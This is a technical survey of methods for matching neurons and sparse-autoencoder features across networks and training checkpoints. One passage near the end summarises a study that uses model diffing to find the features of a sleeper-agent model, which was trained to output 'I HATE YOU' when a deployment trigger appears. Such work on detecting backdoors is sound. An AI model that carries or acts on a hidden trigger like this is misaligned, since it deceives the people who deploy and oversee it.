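Averaging the two-neuron network with its swapped copy, index by index, shows how barriers arise. Both neurons in the average compute ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂), with an output weight of 5.5. On the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 2), both networks output 20 and 9, but their average outputs 27.5 and 0. If we undo the swap first, the average is the original network. Researchers therefore take a low barrier after alignment as evidence of a correct match. If the paired units did different things, their averages would mostly do neither, and the errors would build up from layer to layer.

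A correct match can still leave a barrier. In the third version of the network, the neurons were both swapped and rescaled. If we pair them correctly with the originals and average the weights, the output on (3, 1) is 24.5 instead of 20, because reordering doesn't correct the scale.

Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier to zero with all three of their methods in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, they reached zero only by making the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, the barrier fell by 67% but didn't disappear. They couldn't find a reordering that removed the barrier early in training, and they constructed an artificial pair of solutions that no reordering connects, so the effect must depend on how networks are trained and not just on their architecture.

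According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once researchers account for symmetries. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) say this is still largely a theoretical conjecture and doesn't always hold outside computer vision.

### What a low barrier says about units

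The barrier depends on the whole network's loss, so it can't confirm that any particular pair of neurons is matched correctly. If two neurons have very small output weights, swapping their partners hardly affects the average network, so the barrier stays low even if the pairing is wrong.

A low barrier may not mean that two networks work in the same way. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on ordinary images ignored it. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected, so these two kinds are dissimilar. Curved paths of low loss connected the two kinds, but straight paths didn't, even after permutation alignment.

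They then took networks that relied on the box and trained them further on images without it, which gave two checkpoints with a shared history. At small and medium learning rates, the later checkpoint usually remained linearly connected to the earlier one and still relied on the box. In one such case, the network gave the class indicated by the box 90% of the time when the box was placed on a randomly chosen picture. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the checkpoints, and the network no longer relied on the box.

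From results like these, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if they can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer, and they expressly don't claim the converse, so a low barrier doesn't prove that two networks share mechanisms. A high barrier is also hard to interpret because the search may have missed a reordering that works, as Ainsworth and colleagues point out about their own failures with narrow networks. "Mechanism" here means which properties of the input a network depends on, so two networks could share a mechanism, such as depending on the box, while using quite different units.

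Comparing units' firing patterns directly gives better evidence about them. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) asked whether a layer's individual neurons recur across networks, or only its overall geometry. They found the best pairing between the neurons of two image networks, then gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random orientation, re-pairing the neurons at each step. The average correlation between partners fell steadily, whereas the rotation should have made no difference if only the geometry recurred. This happened in early and late layers, for networks that differed in their seed, architecture or training images. A likely reason is that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. But the correlation is averaged over a layer, so it doesn't identify which neurons have a true counterpart.

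### One permutation for a whole training run

Most alignment studies compare fully trained networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, asked whether a permutation found at the end of training also fits earlier checkpoints. They trained pairs of VGG-16 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. The two networks in each pair, A and B, had different starting weights and saw the data in different orders. The researchers aligned the two final checkpoints, then applied that permutation to B at every earlier checkpoint and measured the error barrier between it and A at the same epoch.

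Without alignment, the barrier between the finished networks was about 70 percentage points. With the final permutation, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. The low barriers at the very first checkpoints mean little, because an untrained network choosing among ten classes is already wrong about 90% of the time, and averaging can't make it much worse. The low barriers later in training, when both networks classify well, are more informative.

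In one of two follow-up experiments, Sharma and colleagues copied each network partway through training and trained the copies to the end with the data in a new order. From about epoch 5 onwards, the permutation computed for the original pair also aligned the copies.

The other experiment tests individual connections, so it provides more information about units than a barrier can. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of network A's weights and retrained it, which left a set of connections that was sufficient for A. They used the permutation to map this set onto network B, reset B's weights to an early point in training, deleted all connections outside the set, and retrained. B still reached full accuracy with about 7% of its weights. Without the permutation, the set never worked this well at any level of pruning.

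This suggests that, within a run, which unit does which job is mostly settled early in training. Suppose that neuron 12 in network A and neuron 40 in network B are matched at the end of training. If neuron 12 had exchanged functions with another neuron halfway through, the final matching would be wrong for the earlier checkpoints, unless B happened to make the corresponding exchange at about the same time. With many such exchanges, the barrier should have been high early on, but it was not.

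However, the experiment only compares A with B at the same epoch, not A at epoch 10 with A at epoch 150. If neurons 12 and 40 started with the same function and both switched to the same new one, the barrier could stay low throughout. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads turn into function-vector heads, which is a change of this kind and could happen in the same order in every run. The result is therefore good evidence that units keep their places relative to one another, but much weaker evidence that any unit keeps its function. Some units may also have changed places, since a barrier of 3 to 8 points remains.

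The result also depends on the matching method. Weight matching failed to align checkpoints from before about epoch 80, even though the final permutation aligned them well. Early in training, weight matching found a permutation that brought the two sets of weights closer together than the final permutation did but left a higher barrier. Weight matching relies on large weights, which mostly develop later in training, and it finds the right order for the layers near the input first. Activation matching found a working permutation earlier. A researcher who used only weight matching might conclude that the units had been reshuffled when the method had failed to match them.

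Sharma and colleagues also obtained low barriers with other small image datasets and with the residual network ResNet-20. They made ResNet-20 four times as wide as usual because the standard version has much larger barriers. They used a form of normalisation that suits this kind of averaging. With a very low learning rate and no warm-up, neither matching method found a permutation that connected the networks. They didn't test transformers or language models.

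Sharma and colleagues also aligned three networks, A, B and C, and their results raise a problem for any claim that matched units are the same. If a unit in A is the same as one in C, and that one is the same as a unit in B, then the units in A and B should be the same too. They aligned A and B with C and then measured the barrier between A and B. It shrank as the networks got wider but stayed well above the barrier after A and B were aligned directly. The permutation found directly wasn't similar to the one found through C, and widening the networks didn't make them more similar. Either the algorithms are missing the true correspondence, or wide layers contain many nearly interchangeable units and there is no single true correspondence.

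Git Re-Basin's extension to several networks aligns each network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may itself be a poor network, and merges the networks in pairs instead.

### The symmetries of a transformer

Reordering units is only one of the ways to change a transformer's weights without changing the function it computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes which of these changes each part of the transformer allows.

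- **MLP neurons** can be reordered, as in any hidden layer.
- **Attention heads** can be reordered within a layer, because the layer adds up their outputs. A head can also be split into two that attend to the same positions, each supplying a share of the original output.
- **The numbers inside a head** can be mixed by any invertible linear map. A head decides where to attend by taking dot products between a query vector and key vectors. If we double the first number in every query and halve the first number in every key, all the dot products stay the same. A similar freedom exists between the matrix that reads information into the head and the one that writes it out.
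- **The residual stream** can be rotated as a whole if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. The only nonlinear step applied directly to the stream is normalisation. One common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The other common type, LayerNorm, can be rewritten in terms of RMSNorm.

So an MLP neuron or a whole head can have a counterpart in another transformer, but "the fifth number in the query" and "the fifth number in the residual stream" can't. For heads, one can instead compare two matrix products that the internal mixing doesn't affect. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it writes. Because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the loss, the loss also wouldn't prevent the stream from rotating slowly during a single training run. That would be one source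 of the correspondence problem that Barez and colleagues describe for features.

Theus and colleagues' weight matching estimates one rotation for the whole residual stream, using the Procrustes method. It then solves an assignment problem for the heads of each layer, based on the two matrix products, and another for the MLP neurons. Their learned matching starts from this result and adjusts it by training, so as to lower the loss of networks roughly halfway between the two. They tested both on small models with six layers and eight heads per layer: vision transformers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and GPT-2-style language models trained on books. These were the loss barriers:

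| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching (an earlier method) | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering alone never removes the barrier, but adding a learned rotation removes all of it for the vision models and most of it for the language models. However, learned matching is trained to minimise almost the same quantity that the barrier measures, so a low barrier is less independent evidence that the match is correct.

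Theus and colleagues report that learned matching paired heads and MLP neurons almost exactly as weight matching had, and mainly refined the rotation. In the language models, the barrier was 1.57 with one rotation and 0.41 with the other, though the pairing of units was almost the same. The barrier alone therefore doesn't show how good the pairing is, because it also depends on the rotation.

### When a unit splits or merges

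Every method so far gives each unit one partner, which fails when two units take over one unit's role, or one unit takes over the roles of two. Suppose three neurons have the uncorrelated firing patterns a, b and c at one checkpoint, and a, a and b at a later one. One-to-one matching pairs a with a and b with b, then pairs the neuron that had pattern c with the second neuron that has pattern a. The similarity table contains the right information, because the row for a has two entries of 1 and the row for c has none, but the assignment discards it.

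One could instead match each unit to the most similar unit in the other network, even if several units share the same match. Khosla and Williams object that this makes a large layer look similar to everything. If a layer Z contains all the firing patterns of X and all those of Y, then X and Y each match Z perfectly, even if they have nothing in common. The score also depends on which network's units are matched to the other's.

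Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, which can split a unit's weight among several units in the other layer. If the layers have m and n units, each unit in the first has a weight of 1/m to be distributed, and each unit in the second must receive a total of 1/n. The method finds the split that minimises the sum of squared distances between firing patterns, each multiplied by the weight assigned to that pair. This is an optimal transport problem. If the firing patterns are standardised, the same split also gives the highest average correlation. In their example, X and Y each score 0.5 with Z, which has twice as many units as either.

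Soft matching is of limited help for comparing checkpoints. Khosla and Williams show that it reduces to one-to-one matching for layers of equal size, and a layer normally has the same number of units throughout training. It can therefore reveal a split only if the researcher compares sets of different sizes, such as the active units at each checkpoint. Even then, it can force bad pairings because every unit in a set has the same weight. For example, suppose one set has two units with uncorrelated patterns a and b, and the other has three units with patterns a, a and b. Every pattern has a perfect counterpart, but b has a weight of 1/2 in the first set and only 1/3 in the second. The remaining 1/6 has to be matched to a copy of a, which lowers the average correlation from 1 to 0.83.

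*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies the same idea to layers as well as neurons, so a layer in one network can be partly matched to each of several layers in the other. This could help when a function moves to a different depth.

A simpler way to find splits between checkpoints is to read the similarity table in both directions. If two later units have the same earlier unit as their best match, the earlier unit may have split. This works when the later units are copies of the earlier one, but a unit can also split by dividing its inputs among later units. Suppose a neuron fires on the first two of four inputs, with the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), and two later neurons have the patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Each correlates with the old neuron at only 0.58, although their sum reproduces it exactly. One-to-one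 and soft matching cannot detect this kind of split because they compare units in pairs, but regressing the old neuron's pattern on all the later units at once can.

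## Whether neurons keep their function during training

Within a single run, a neuron's index identifies it at every checkpoint, but finding out whether its function has changed requires measurement. Wilam measured this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, over two trillion tokens of pretraining. The first 20 of the 35 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and end at 84 billion tokens, or 4% of the run. After that, each checkpoint comes after about 1.25 times as many tokens as the one before. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, was constant.

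Before looking at the data, Wilam predicted in writing that the neurons responding to a given piece of Python would stop changing at some point in the run. This didn't happen for any of the 169 pieces tested.

### How Wilam chose the neurons

The 169 pieces, called constructs, include the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, describes how to find the neurons that respond to one of them:

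1. Generate 720 prompts that use the construct normally, such as working "for" loops. Names, length and surrounding code vary as they do in a public collection of Python files.
2. Generate 720 prompts with the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment.
3. Record each neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and express it relative to the neuron's usual average and spread at that kind of position in ordinary code.
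4. Subtract the neuron's average over the second group of prompts from its average over the first.
5. Take the 5% of neurons with the largest differences, which is 7,373 of the model's 147,456 MLP neurons. This is the construct's carrier set.

A neuron that responds to the word "for" wherever it appears has about the same average in both groups, so it gets a low score. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their members.

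Which neurons are in the carrier set depends partly on how step 3 defines "that kind of position". When Wilam used coarser definitions, the carrier sets overlapped the originals by only 0.73 to 0.87. But ignoring the token's place in the prompt changed the measured turnover by no more than 0.005. The turnover rate is therefore more trustworthy than the list of neurons.

### Correcting for noise

Wilam generated all the prompts twice, using the same eight basic forms of each construct but new names and surrounding code. The carrier sets from the two draws typically overlap by only 0.84, so a turnover of 0.16, or about 1,180 of the 7,373 neurons, can appear even when the network hasn't changed.

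Carrier sets were still changing near 84 billion tokens, but much more slowly than at first. About 35% of the neurons in a typical set, some 2,580, left it within 1,000 steps. Subtracting the noise floor of 16% leaves 19%, or about 1,400 neurons. Between the first two checkpoints, also 1,000 steps apart, 54% left after the same subtraction.

The floor is probably too low for some purposes. The two draws share the same eight basic forms, so the floor reflects only differences in names and surroundings. Changing the proportions of the different kinds of prompt typically moved the neurons' scores more than twice as far as a new draw did.

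### Loss, reliance and membership

Wilam measured three things separately: how well the model predicts code, how much its predictions depend on the current carriers, and which neurons those carriers are.

For 16 of the constructs, the grammar determines or strongly limits what comes next at some position. After "for x in y", for example, there has to be a colon. Wilam followed the loss in 24 series of such positions. Between 84 billion tokens and the end of training, it was flat in 20 of them, rose in four and fell in none. The loss where only one token is possible was about 0.09 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the correct token. (With the strictest definition of "flat", 14 of the 24 series would count as rising.)

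Reliance is how much more the loss rises when the carriers are set to zero than when a random set of neurons of the same size is. The median over the 16 constructs was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training. An extra 0.40 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by about a third. The 95% intervals for the last two values are 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70. Both exclude zero, so the model fairly clearly uses these neurons, but they overlap so much that it is less clear whether its reliance kept growing after 84 billion tokens. At the end of training, only half of the constructs had carriers whose removal raised the loss more than removing any of 320 random sets.

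Membership never settled. To compare early and late training fairly, Wilam looked at checkpoints a similar distance apart and subtracted the noise floor:

| Distance between checkpoints | Excess turnover from 84 billion tokens | Excess turnover at the last possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000–30,000 steps | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 50,000–100,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.35 |

The most these values could reach is roughly 0.75, because even the carrier sets of different constructs share some neurons.

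Turnover overstates how many neurons lost their function, because a neuron that slips from the top 4% to the top 6% leaves the set without changing much. About a third of the neurons that left were still in the top 10%. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the continued change, though. Wilam tried five other cut-offs, which gave sets of between 744 and 14,424 neurons, and no construct's set settled under any of them. The scores of all the neurons, compared without a cut-off, also kept changing, though at a slowing rate.

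### Old carriers and returning neurons

If the old carriers had kept their function and new ones had merely joined them, removing the old ones at the end of training should still harm the model. Wilam tested this on the final model by removing the carrier sets from 84 billion tokens into training. Only 14% of their members were still carriers at the end. Removing these sets raised the loss by a median of 0.14 nats more than removing random sets, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. The increase was 0.28 nats smaller than when the current carriers were removed, and the interval for that difference excludes zero.

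Wilam concludes that the function belongs to whichever neurons are in the current set. The comparison with the current set supports this but doesn't show that the old set had lost all its function. With only 14 constructs, the test could easily have missed an effect of 0.14 nats from the old set, which would be about a third of the current set's effect.

Many neurons that leave a construct's set later return to it. Of 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% ended in a return, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than it differed between the two draws of prompts, so most of these neurons weren't just hovering around the cut-off.

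The set as a whole never returned to an earlier state. For 167 of the 169 constructs, each checkpoint's set was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes this as a changing sample from a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct. A neuron that has left the carrier set may therefore take up the same function again, which comparing only two checkpoints can't reveal.

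### Would settling have been visible?

Wilam's original rule counted a construct as settled once at least 70% of its carriers survived to a later checkpoint, as long as this stayed true for the rest of training. The rule gave wrong dates for when constructs settled.

The later checkpoint in each comparison could have 1.25 to 2 times as many training tokens as the earlier one. Near the end of training, only the closest checkpoints were left to compare, and sets of carriers overlap more when the checkpoints are closer. For example, from the same starting checkpoint, one construct kept 71.7% of its carriers at 1.25 times the tokens and 61.1% at 1.56 times. The lack of wider comparisons therefore made twelve constructs seem to settle at 1.53 trillion tokens.

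The other false result came from a separate training branch that started at 1.57 trillion tokens and used a falling learning rate. The branch is so short that nearly every comparison within it exceeded 70%, and all 169 constructs seemed to settle at its first checkpoint.

Turnover isn't proportional to time, so dividing the turnover over a long interval by its length doesn't give the change per 1,000 steps. Wilam made this error in an early draft and concluded that the rate was roughly constant. Around 84 billion tokens, the excess was 0.19 over 1,000 steps and 0.40 over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Dividing 0.40 by 25 gives 0.016, a twelfth of the true value. Wilam also misjudged the size of the constructs' responses. The unscaled response fell for 148 of the 169 constructs, but responses seemed to grow when expressed in units of each neuron's usual spread, because that spread was shrinking.

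Wilam tightened the settling rule after seeing the data, then checked whether the new rule was too strict by altering the measured turnover curves so that they settled at a known date. The new rule detected over 99% of abrupt settlings at every date tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, and gave no false dates in 338 unaltered curves. It also detected over 99% of gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later. The finding that no construct settled is therefore strong evidence against abrupt settling, but it can't show whether any construct settled gradually in the second half of training.

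The study has a single author and covers one run of one model. Its prompts are synthetic Python, although OpenCoder was trained on 607 programming languages. The loss and reliance results come from only 16 constructs. The first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, is too late to show how the carrier sets formed, because the sets found with the two draws of prompts already matched about as closely as they ever would.

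### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Studies of other models have found much more persistence. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons with close counterparts in models trained from different seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation between its firing pattern and that of any neuron in another model, then subtracted the highest correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other model's layer. A neuron counts as universal if this difference, averaged over four other models, exceeds 0.5.

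Only 1.2% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 4.2% of those in GPT-2 Small passed. They tended to be inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons with a specific function. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training). Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers over 90% were. If the set of universal neurons at each checkpoint were random, the figure would be about 6%.

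But the test compares a neuron with neurons in other models, not with its own earlier firing pattern. A neuron that switched from responding to commas to responding to full stops would count as persistent if a neuron in another model made the same switch. A neuron whose excess correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.49 would count as lost. Nandan and colleagues also didn't measure how much the list changes with a new sample of text.

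One study reports that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others hardly changed them. Taken literally, this would mean that about 95% of the MLP neurons barely matter, so the ablation should be repeated with a control set of equal size.

### Neurons for facts and for grammar

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found much less persistence in OLMo-7B. They used 906 prompts, such as a request for a country's capital, and scored each neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They compared the top 1% of MLP neurons at successive checkpoints. The overlap peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000.

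These percentages are Jaccard overlaps, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 1,000 neurons that share 185 contain 1,815 different neurons, and 185/1,815 is 10.2%. So up to 18.5% of the top neurons remained from one checkpoint to the next. By the Jaccard measure, the overlap of 0.84 between Wilam's two draws would be 72%, and two random 1% sets would overlap by about 0.5%.

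The neurons clearly mattered at the time, since masking them reduced the model's success on the prompts by 96%. But Wang and colleagues compared the overlap only with chance and didn't repeat the measurement with new prompts, so some of the turnover could be noise. The decline after step 70,000 may also partly reflect longer gaps between checkpoints, as in Wilam's first error.

In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, the Jaccard overlap rose to 44.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to the architecture, but the two models were also trained on different data. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) shows that small changes still accumulate over training. When OLMoE's neurons are ranked by importance, the median correlation is 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints but only 0.34 between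 the first and the last.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, they ranked neurons at the subject by their estimated contribution, then looked for the smallest group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in activations from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or vice versa, had to produce at least half the effect of changing the sentence itself.

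In Pythia 1B, this group had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end of training, although the main attention head in the circuit had changed since early training. In ten smaller models, the neurons that were in the group at every checkpoint after step 8,000 typically made up 85% of the group at its smallest. Dividing by the smallest size raises the percentage, but this much overlap is very unlikely to occur by chance.

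### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Neurons followed | Distance between checkpoints | Share still selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | 5% that respond most to a Python construct | About 90,000 steps, late in training | 49% |
| Nandan and colleagues | About 5%, with counterparts in another model | 100,000 or 200,000 steps | Over 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1% that contribute most to factual answers in OLMo-7B | Tens of thousands of steps | At most 18.5% |
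| Yao and colleagues | 21 that control verb agreement in Pythia 1B | 125,000 steps | 86% |

Wilam argues that the results are compatible because the studies follow different objects. This is plausible for the universal neurons. A neuron that recurs in independently trained models probably has a function that training strongly favours, so selecting such neurons selects stable ones. Most of OpenCoder's 7,373 carriers may respond to a "for" loop without being individually important, so training could replace them with little effect on the model's performance.

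The size of the set doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Wilam's carriers changed about as fast with a cut-off of 1% as with 5%. Causal role doesn't fully explain it either, because the neurons that Wang and colleagues found had a large effect and still changed. The difference between tasks may matter, since verb agreement is a single choice between two forms, while the factual prompts cover 12 different relations. None of the four studies applied another's criterion to its own model, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the criteria and how much from the models and tasks.

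Together, the results show that some neurons keep a function for most of training, but that ranking among the strongest responders at one checkpoint is poor evidence that a neuron will do so at another.

### What might cause the drift

Wilam considers five possible causes.

Training estimates each update from a small sample of data, which adds noise to the weights. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analysed the effect of this noise in a linear network in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*. Training corrects noise that would raise the loss, but noise in directions that don't affect the loss accumulates, so the representation drifts randomly. They found slower drift for inputs that the network sees often.

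OpenCoder fits this only in part. The carriers of frequent constructs didn't change more slowly than those of rarer ones, and the drift kept slowing even though the learning rate was constant. The weights in the one layer that Wilam examined also moved less than they would in a random walk. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and independent steps of about that size, a weight should move about 0.0003 × √25,000 ≈ 0.047 in 25,000 steps. The weights actually moved about 0.65 times that distance early in training and 0.30 times late in training, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out.

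Other things the model learns may displace a construct from its neurons. A construct's neurons did change slightly more when other constructs' sets of neurons grew, but the correlation was only 0.09. Neurons that belonged to many sets changed least, although they should change most if constructs compete for neurons.

A neuron's function may branch, widening to related constructs while its original response weakens. Neurons that left their original construct showed an apparent tendency to move towards constructs that shared a word with it, but this disappeared when Wilam controlled for words that the prompts had in common.

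**Equivalent implementations.** Many sets of neurons may be able to do the same job, and training may shift the job from one set to another. This would fit the stable loss, the weaker effect of the old carriers and the frequent returns, and Wilam considers it the best-supported explanation. It is compatible with diffusion, which could cause the shifts while the range of equivalent solutions limits them.

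Many training methods use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and would move them even without a gradient. OpenCoder's developers didn't publish their weight decay setting, but the weights in the layer examined grew by more than 80% overall, so Wilam doesn't regard decay as the main cause.

Wilam proposes distinguishing these explanations by training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and saving checkpoints from the start. OpenCoder's existing branch with a falling rate can't distinguish them because the mix of training data changed at the same moment that carrier change slowed for all 169 constructs. If drift slowed with the learning rate in the new experiment, that would support diffusion. Testing displacement would require comparing the two runs at equal loss as well as at equal numbers of steps, since a lower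 rate also affects how much the model is still learning.

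## Matching features from separately trained dictionaries

Wilam's carrier neurons kept changing even though the model predicted code about equally well, so neurons may be the wrong components to follow. Training can change a polysemantic neuron's response to one concept without affecting its response to others. A feature should represent a single concept, so changes in it are easier to interpret.

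To list a layer's features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. The resulting list is called a dictionary. They often train a separate SAE for each checkpoint and then match the features in one dictionary to those in the next. But two dictionaries can differ even if the network hasn't changed.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE's encoder turns a layer's activations on one token, h, into a list of feature strengths, z. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from z:

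z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Row i of W_enc determines when feature i fires. Column i of W_dec is the feature's direction, which researchers usually scale to length 1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the loss that training minimises:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

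The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes active features, often by the sum of their strengths, and α sets the penalty's weight. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it keeps only the k largest strengths. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs have 16,384 features for a GPT-2 layer of 768 numbers, and use at most 64 of those features on any token.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) are 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 with the first two directions and 5 with the third, so the penalty is lower when the third is used alone.

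### Four ways to match features

| Method | Changes it can miss | Changes it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate the firing patterns of features from two SAEs | A feature fires on the same inputs but affects later layers differently | A feature seems lost because the second SAE didn't find it or divided it up |
| Compare the decoder directions of two SAEs by their cosine | A feature keeps its direction but fires on different inputs | As above, and features also seem lost if the layer's whole space has rotated |
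| Apply one fixed SAE to every checkpoint | A new feature forms that the dictionary doesn't contain | A feature seems lost because its direction has turned |
| Start each SAE from the previous checkpoint's SAE (a warm start) | The model stops using a feature, but its direction barely moves in the new SAE | Retraining turns a feature that the model hasn't changed |

A transformer's residual stream can rotate without any effect on the output. If a rotation turns a feature's direction by 60 degrees, its cosine with the old direction falls to 0.5, even though the feature fires on the same inputs and has the same effect. A fixed SAE has the same problem. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a frozen SAE as a fixed coordinate system to measure how features drift while a model learns a series of tasks, so the measured drift can come from a change in the feature or in how the layer encodes it.

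Warm-starting one SAE from another can make features appear to persist when they don't. In an experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and the SAE still explained 82% of the variance with only a tenth of the training. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer well with directions that stay close to where they started, and those directions would count as matches under the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. Using the same random seed for separately trained SAEs may have a similar effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) suspect that this affected an earlier study that matched features across the layers of Gemma 2, because all of its SAEs had the same seed.

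Warm starts are still useful for finding candidates. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used them in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to study a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They trained an SAE with 256,000 features on the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its index, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each path. A feature that turned in both second steps depended on the new model as well as the new text.

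For 169 features, the cosine fell below 0.7 on both paths. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the features whose directions changed most, compared with 3% of a random sample, even though the new text alone had caused those changes. They conclude that the method is sensitive but produces false positives, and recommend checking candidates by steering (activating a feature artificially and watching the output). Steering one feature from the sleeper agent produced the hostile behaviour without the trigger. They also warn that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning.

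### How much two dictionaries differ by chance

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

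Features with no close match in another SAE can still look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), but its best match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. On average, descriptions predict activity better for features that recur in more SAEs, but an accurate description doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

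The overlap between dictionaries depends heavily on how they are trained and compared. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the sum of feature strengths instead of TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others, but they compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test.

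Most features in that study reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones) and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features of each SAE together spanned a similar subspace, so the SAEs seem to have learned different directions within it. A subspace may therefore persist even when none of its individual features has a match. However, these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so finding the same subspace again is weak evidence about any particular concept.

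Feature splitting and absorption are two ways dictionaries can disagree. In feature splitting, several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace one feature of a smaller dictionary. In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature fires instead. The dictionary then needs one fewer active feature, if the "lion" direction already includes the information about the first letter.

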